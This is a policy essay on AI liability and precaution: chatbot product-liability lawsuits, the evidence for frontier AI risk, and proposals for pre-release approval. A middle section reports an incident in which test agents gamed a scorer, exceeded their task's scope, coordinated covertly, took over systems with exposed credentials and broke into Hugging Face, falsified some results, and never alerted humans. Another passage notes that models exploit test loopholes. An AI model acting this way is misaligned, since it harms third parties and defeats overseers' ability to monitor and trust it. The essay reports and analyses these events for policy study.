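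In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law on negligence, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claimed that a company's or a user's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone whose claim falls outside product law, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system, still has to rely on national rules and other EU laws.

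### Proving the cause

An injured person has to show both that the product was dangerous and that it caused the injury. In the US, the usual standard for proving causation is "more likely than not."

If plaintiffs must show that a product more likely than not caused their injury, statistical evidence can make all their claims succeed or all of them fail, depending roughly on whether the product doubled the risk. Hoover and colleagues found infertility rates of 33% among daughters exposed to DES and 16% among other women. If the groups were otherwise alike, DES accounted for 17 of the 33 points, or about 52% of the cases among exposed women. On these figures alone, every infertile daughter who was exposed could win, although nearly half of them would have been infertile anyway. If DES had raised the rate only to 24%, it would have caused a third of the cases and every claim would have failed.

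A federal appeals court used this reasoning in a case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's methods are scientifically sound before letting a jury hear the evidence. Judges can ask whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. In 1995 the appeals court excluded the families' experts, partly because they could not show that Bendectin doubled the risk of birth defects.

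The alarm over Bendectin appears to have been false. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits, although the FDA had not found it unsafe, and American women could not buy an approved drug with the same combination of ingredients until 2013. So liability can drive a safe product off the market just as a ban can. A strict rule on expert evidence makes that less likely, but it also makes it harder for the first victims of a real hazard to win, because they may sue before anyone has done the studies they need.

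Victims of DES could often prove what had harmed them but not who had made it, because about 200 companies had sold the drug and their mothers had taken the pills decades earlier. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed one victim to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. If 1,000 victims had each lost $100,000, a company with a tenth of the market would pay $10 million, the same amount it would owe if its own 100 victims could identify it.

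Courts have seldom extended market-share liability beyond DES. It worked there because every maker's pills were equally dangerous, and many judges refused to apply it to asbestos products, whose dangers varied. AI models vary too, so a developer with strong safeguards could reasonably object to paying for a cyberattack just because it has a quarter of the market.

Identifying the model may be difficult in any case. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a woman who may never learn that the criminal who stole her bank password used AI. If the criminal used a model on the developer's servers, the company's records might reveal it, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no such record.

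People who have been exposed to a danger but are still healthy seldom receive damages. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who worked in the tunnels around New York's Grand Central Terminal, breathed asbestos dust for about three years. His experts estimated that this had added between 1% and 5% to his risk of dying from an asbestos disease. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused him damages for distress while he had no symptoms, and refused a lump sum for medical check-ups. The judges feared a flood of claims, many of them trivial, that could use up money needed by people who were ill. Some state courts do award the cost of monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's Supreme Court awarded it to residents who had drunk contaminated well water, but refused to compensate them for the increased risk itself.

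There is a case for compensating people for being exposed to a risk, even if they are never injured. If 100 people each have a 2% chance of a $1 million injury, paying each of them $20,000 now costs the same, on average, as waiting and paying $1 million to each person who is injured. Waiting directs the money to the people who were harmed, provided the firm can still pay. But it also means the firm pays no damages for a near miss. If an AI developer's carelessness almost causes a disaster, private lawsuits will do little to make it more careful.

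### Is a chatbot a product?

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known ruling on AI and product liability.

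The companies argued that the app was a service, so product law did not apply. The judge distinguished the app from the ideas in it. Courts do not generally treat words and images as products, and they have rejected claims that a video game was defective because its story inspired a killing. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product when a crash victim claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia objected to what the characters had told her son, but she also claimed that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that the company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from these design defects.

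The judge also found that the companies could owe a duty of care, because they had released something that created a foreseeable risk that they could control. According to the complaint, Google had earlier refused to release a chatbot that the founders built there, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. If Garcia could prove this, the companies would find it hard to claim that the danger was unknown. Their free-speech defence did not succeed at that stage, because the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

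The ruling has limited authority because it came from one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 the judge refused to let the companies appeal early (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The legal scholar Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

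The main rulings of 2026 have moved cases forward without settling whether ChatGPT is a product. In February a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against its maker, OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the twelve cases, five of which concern deaths. Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April a federal judge allowed that suit to continue, but he decided only that it could run alongside a similar case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

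A California ruling about social media may turn out to be more important. On 9 June a judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user. The judge distinguished a platform's design from its content, much as the Florida judge had done, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal.

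The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot. A social media company can point to a user who wrote a harmful post, but a chatbot's replies come from the model that the developer trained. A judge could conclude that the replies are part of the design, or that nearly every claim about a chatbot is about content. Google took the second view in a May 2026 motion, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

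A plaintiff can avoid the product question by suing under another area of law. In July a Delaware judge let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over AI output that falsely said he had committed crimes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Product claims can also fail because of the type of harm. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed gambling addiction claims against DraftKings because the state's product law requires a physical injury, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports.

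On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A week later, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

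Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families will have to prove causation. They have better evidence than most victims, because the chat logs record what the model wrote and when, but the logs cannot show what the user would have done without the model. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, OpenAI has blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Developers will find it harder to claim that such use was unforeseeable in later cases, since each suit gives them further notice of the danger.

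## Is the evidence about frontier AI strong enough to justify precaution?

The judges in the Pfizer case let the Council ban virginiamycin without proof of harm because scientific studies adequately supported the suspicion of harm. Whether the evidence about frontier AI meets that standard depends on the harm in question. AI agents have already broken into a company's servers, but no model has caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

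*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

### What tests of the models show

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

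Results like these are good evidence of ability but only indirect evidence of danger. A model may answer hard questions about viruses without being much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is enough to justify restrictions if makers must show that their models are safe, but not if the government must show that they are dangerous.

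Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the test would detect the ability nine times out of ten, but only to about 5% if the test would detect it half the time.

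### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

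In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when agents in training that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The store crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

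By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually reached 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

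### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

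The attack began with a badly designed test, ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers without breaking in, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They were wrong, and could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

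One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

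Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of the task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

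Agents falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer, and agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. It made mistakes, and they could not be sure it was honest.

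Their agreement with OpenAI left out how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover the last two, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The break-in is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a serious cyberattack that nobody asked for, and that a leading developer can fail to notice it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the models' behaviour was as much to blame as its own security.

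The attack is much weaker evidence that models would try to kill people or take power. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. That may be true, but the outside investigators did not check it. Developers that want to know what their models can do will keep testing them with safeguards off, so this kind of accident could happen again before a model is released.

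How much the break-in should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose an official thought there was a 1% chance that current methods would eventually produce a catastrophic loss of control, and considers an incident like this three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The official's estimate should then rise to about 3%. Someone who thinks careless testing would have caused the same incident either way should barely change their estimate.

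### Low-risk findings and slower forecasts

Some developers have looked for catastrophic risk in their own models and found little. In October 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible". METR's review makes the assessment more credible, but the assessment covered only one model, and developers replace their models every few months. A company also has an interest in finding that its product is safe. The 2025 findings on biological weapons deserve more weight because they led companies to restrict products they wanted to sell.

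Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, to estimate the risk by 2100. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a period of five years or less, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%.

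Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On average, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. This error is a reason to discount predictions of slow progress, but forecasters who misjudge how fast models improve could still be right that people will control them. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

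These forecasts are the weakest evidence because nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Their main use is to show which probabilities informed people take seriously.

### Which harms pass the legal test?

Under the Pfizer test, the answer differs from one harm to another:

| Feared harm | Main evidence | Adequate support for the suspicion? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack | Agents have carried one out, and companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools | Yes |
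| Help with making biological weapons | Developers' tests could not rule it out | Probably, but nobody has measured how much the models help |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Agents ignored the limits of a task and escaped their test environment; forecasts conflict | Enough to investigate and monitor; disputed for anything costly |

For the third harm, loss of control, the court's most important requirement is proportionality. A judge could accept that the risk is more than conjecture and still strike down a ban on all new models as excessive.

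Gardiner's conditions for maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome, lead to a similar result. Two of them are met, since nobody has reliable probabilities and the worst outcome is plainly unacceptable. But Gardiner also requires that people care little about what they would give up. This condition is easy to accept if the precaution is some extra reporting by developers, but not if it might delay better medical treatment. The ruin argument of Taleb and his co-authors applies to human extinction if anything does, but it supports halting development only if the halt doesn't also risk ruin.

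### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive data.

Some politicians and researchers ask for better evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued the same year that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies.

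In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding proof before regulating favours inaction, because the available evidence is incomplete in predictable ways. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are hard to measure in a laboratory. A run of successes can also hide a danger, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Companies that are not legally required to document risks have a reason not to, because their own emails could help a plaintiff in court.

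Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". This comparison is less persuasive, because people who resist a false alarm also ask for evidence, and the history of tobacco cannot show whether AI is a real danger or a false alarm. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they do not refute the researchers' argument.

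More usefully, Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (for example by banning a use), from process rules, which govern how developers work (for example by making them register large models or report incidents). They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025 they found that, of seven jurisdictions, only the EU had a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents.

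The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and his co-authors objected to *highly committal* policies but called for incident reporting, though they did not say what part regulators should play. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also asks policymakers to set up more reporting by frontier developers. The evidence dilemma is therefore mostly a problem for costly measures that are hard to reverse.

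### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists have not agreed how likely that is. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they say has become a general principle of international law and now applies beyond the environment, together with states' duty under human rights law to protect life.

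Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and its legal status is also unsettled. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was part of general international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward making it so. Both cases concerned food or the environment rather than software.

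The right to life is a stronger basis for precaution. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights says that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private companies, as long as the burden is not disproportionate. A government that knew about the Hugging Face break-in would struggle to argue that a serious AI cyberattack was unforeseeable.

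Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". That standard is too low, because almost any new technology carries a non-zero risk, and the Pfizer court expressly refused to accept hypothetical risks. If Druzin and colleagues are right that a duty exists, it would probably require governments to investigate the threat and take proportionate steps, but it would not determine whether they should pause development.

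### The case for holding back

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 12% as a measurement, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of nearly zero. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would wait until researchers understand the *marginal* risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. He is right that this is what matters. Human hackers could also have broken into Hugging Face, so the marginal risk depends on how much more often such attacks will happen when one company can start tens of thousands of agents at once.

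Restrictions also harm people. Bengio and colleagues note that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that researchers and doctors already benefit from them. If better models would eventually save a million lives a year, delaying them by six months would result in half a million more deaths. Those people would be as hard to identify as the patients who died waiting for the FDA to approve a drug.

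A restriction in one country may let another take the lead. Druzin and colleagues themselves describe how Chinese models have intensified competition with American companies. If today's gaps are similar to the seven months Anderljung and colleagues estimated for GPT-3, a company that paused alone for six months could lose most of its lead, possibly to a less careful rival. Under Steel's consistency requirement, supporters of a pause have to take this danger as seriously as the scenarios that worry them.

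Regulation can also protect established companies. A reporting system that costs $3 million a year is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres, but it could ruin a start-up. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already publicly committed to even the most burdensome measures they propose. That doesn't help start-ups, but a government could spare most small firms by requiring reports only above some threshold of computing power or cost. A threshold would not solve the problem for a pause on the largest models, because the pause would stop new competitors from catching up while the leaders kept selling their existing models.

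### One cheap measure and one costly one

The break-even formula shows how much these objections matter. A measure is worth taking if the probability of harm is greater than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The catastrophe in the 2022 forecasts is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. At $1 million per life, a small fraction of the value American officials use, the loss is $800 trillion.

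Suppose that incident reporting costs $100 million a year, with 20 developers spending $3 million each and a government office spending the rest, and that a worldwide six-month pause costs $200 billion in delayed benefits and idle equipment. Both costs are invented. If the forecast risk is spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.1% is about 0.03% a year and the experts' 12% is about 0.16%. The table uses these yearly figures for reporting and the whole risk to 2100 for the pause.

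| Measure | Share of the loss prevented | Critical probability | Worthwhile on the superforecasters' figure? | Worthwhile on the experts' figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, for one year | 0.01% | 0.125% | No | Yes |
| Reporting, for one year | 0.1% | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes |
| Six-month pause | 0.1% | 25% | No | No |
| Six-month pause | 1% | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Six-month pause | 10% | 0.25% | Yes | Yes |

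Reporting would be worth its cost on both estimates if it prevented one such catastrophe in a thousand. Even if it prevented none, it would be worth its cost if it cut the expected damage from a $5 billion cyberattack by a tenth and the probability of such an attack was above 20% a year. In the Hugging Face case, an outside body that received a report in late June might have asked why agents were exchanging messages. But OpenAI's senior incident staff did not grasp the significance of those messages, so the company could not have reported it.

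Whether the pause is justified depends more on what share of the loss it would prevent than on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. Their estimates differ by a factor of six, while plausible values for the share differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If the six months let researchers find ways to control agents in time, when they otherwise would not have, the share could be several per cent. If developers resumed the same work six months later, the pause would only postpone a catastrophe. If only the more careful developers stopped, the pause could increase the danger, and then no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify it.

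A pause that cost $1 trillion and prevented 1% of the loss would have a critical probability of 12.5%, which is slightly above even the experts' estimate, so it would narrowly fail the test. The result also depends on the size of the loss, which would be much larger for someone who values future generations and smaller for someone who discounts distant harms. A government could therefore require incident reporting without deciding which forecasters to believe. To justify a pause, it would need a credible plan for how researchers would use the time, as well as evidence that rivals would also stop.

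## Should a frontier model need approval before release?

Pre-release approval is stricter than incident reporting but less strict than a pause. Developers can keep building models, but they bear the burden of proof when they want to release one.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. American drug law places both on the maker. Most current American proposals for frontier models would make developers produce evidence or submit to tests, but let them release a model if the results are inconclusive about the danger.

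### How drugs and aircraft earn approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US has to name the condition it treats. It tests the drug on animals, then on a few dozen people, and eventually on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigning some at random to a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the FDA normally agree beforehand on what will count as success. The FDA then judges whether the benefits for patients with that condition outweigh the risks. Even a large trial can miss rare side effects.

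Aircraft makers work from published requirements. For example, the wings must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. A system failure that would cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that by flying, because it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing's analysis of MCAS on the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if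 it activated by mistake.

A frontier model has no fixed use that a trial could test, and no parts with known failure rates. Extra copies do not provide a backup either, because a jailbreak that works on one copy will generally work on all of them.

An examiner can make more progress by starting from a harm instead of a use. To find out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, researchers can set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills and give half the volunteers access to the model. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is small for a drug trial, but the laboratory work takes weeks, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months. Someone would also have to decide, preferably before seeing the results,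 how much help is too much.

Loss of control is harder to examine. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure it or how much AI systems are speeding up their own development. An examiner could inspect a developer's containment and monitoring and read its argument that the model is safe, but would have to judge that argument without an agreed standard for passing.

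### American policy since June 2026

No US federal law requires approval before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for voluntary testing instead. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that also protects government computer systems, uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners".

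The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Officials still have powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

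The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. If that report is right, voluntary testing can delay a release much as an approval rule would, but without anyone having to give reasons.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, but they still do not need the government's permission to release a model. The accord includes commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

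Some members of Congress want to change that. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review compulsory. Democrats won both chambers that month, but by margins well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take.

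### Who would test, and who would decide?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for mandatory testing modeled on the FAA's in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside his essay in June. A rival plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests some models on a voluntary basis. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting by either CAISI or licensed private verifiers. Private verifiers are also central to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the fifth plan in the table, the American AI Security Act.

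| Proposal | Who tests | Against what standard | Who decides | What happens if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophe from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research, with safeguards on | An agency, possibly only through a court | Fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
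| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Methods that CAISI has yet to develop | The developer | The developer publishes the findings and its response, and may release the model |
| Sexton's memo | CAISI or private verifiers | Whether the model is safe to release | CAISI or the verifiers | The model stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model |
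| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer generally has to carry out the recommendations before release |

Amodei's essay is stricter than his company's framework. Amodei writes that if a model falls short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". Anthropic presents the power to block as a range of options and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. Under one of its proposed safeguards, the agency could act only on a specific violation, not on its own view of the danger. Such violations include a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the risk was significant.

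Anthropic later sent Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by showing a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill specifies the size of the harm but apparently not its probability, so a judge would have to decide whether, say, a 1% chance was enough. Developers would have to produce more evidence, but the government would still bear the burden of proof and would presumably lose if the evidence was inconclusive.

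Sexton's plan comes closest to drug approval. He wants any block on a model to be temporary and reversible where possible, and he would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first. But he does not define how safe a model must be, and deciding that is the hardest part of the examiner's job.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that they could work faster than a government agency and would be harder for a president to pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Sexton objects that this leaves the final decision with a political appointee, and that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

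Developers would pay the verifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, having the government rate their work, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment seems especially useful because evaluators could no longer attract business by being lenient. Khan questions whether private verifiers are needed. Governments usually license private assessors when officials have too much work, and there are only about five frontier developers. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the necessary security clearances. For now, government testing looks like the simpler choice, provided Congress pays for it.

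### What if the examiner runs out of time?

OpenAI proposes letting a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act has a similar rule for its 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Khan objects that such a rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. To see why capacity matters, suppose CAISI has one team, which takes a month to examine a model, and developers submit 20 models a year. The team could examine 12. The other eight would be released unexamined under OpenAI's rule, while under a strict approval rule they would join a queue that grew by eight models a year.

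American drug law once worked much as OpenAI proposes. Under a 1938 statute, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A less persistent or busier reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

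For AI, the best default probably depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could release it after a missed deadline and withdraw it if CAISI later found a problem. Some users might do irreversible harm in the meantime, so Khan's suggestion of a short extension makes sense for models that have done badly in early tests. A developer should not release an open-weight model until the examination is finished, because nobody can recall the copies.

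### Secret standards, favouritism and free speech

The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the White House's informal system is worse. A formal agency has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals, and Congress can supervise it. Under the current system, developers do not know what would make a model too dangerous to release or what powers officials might use against it.

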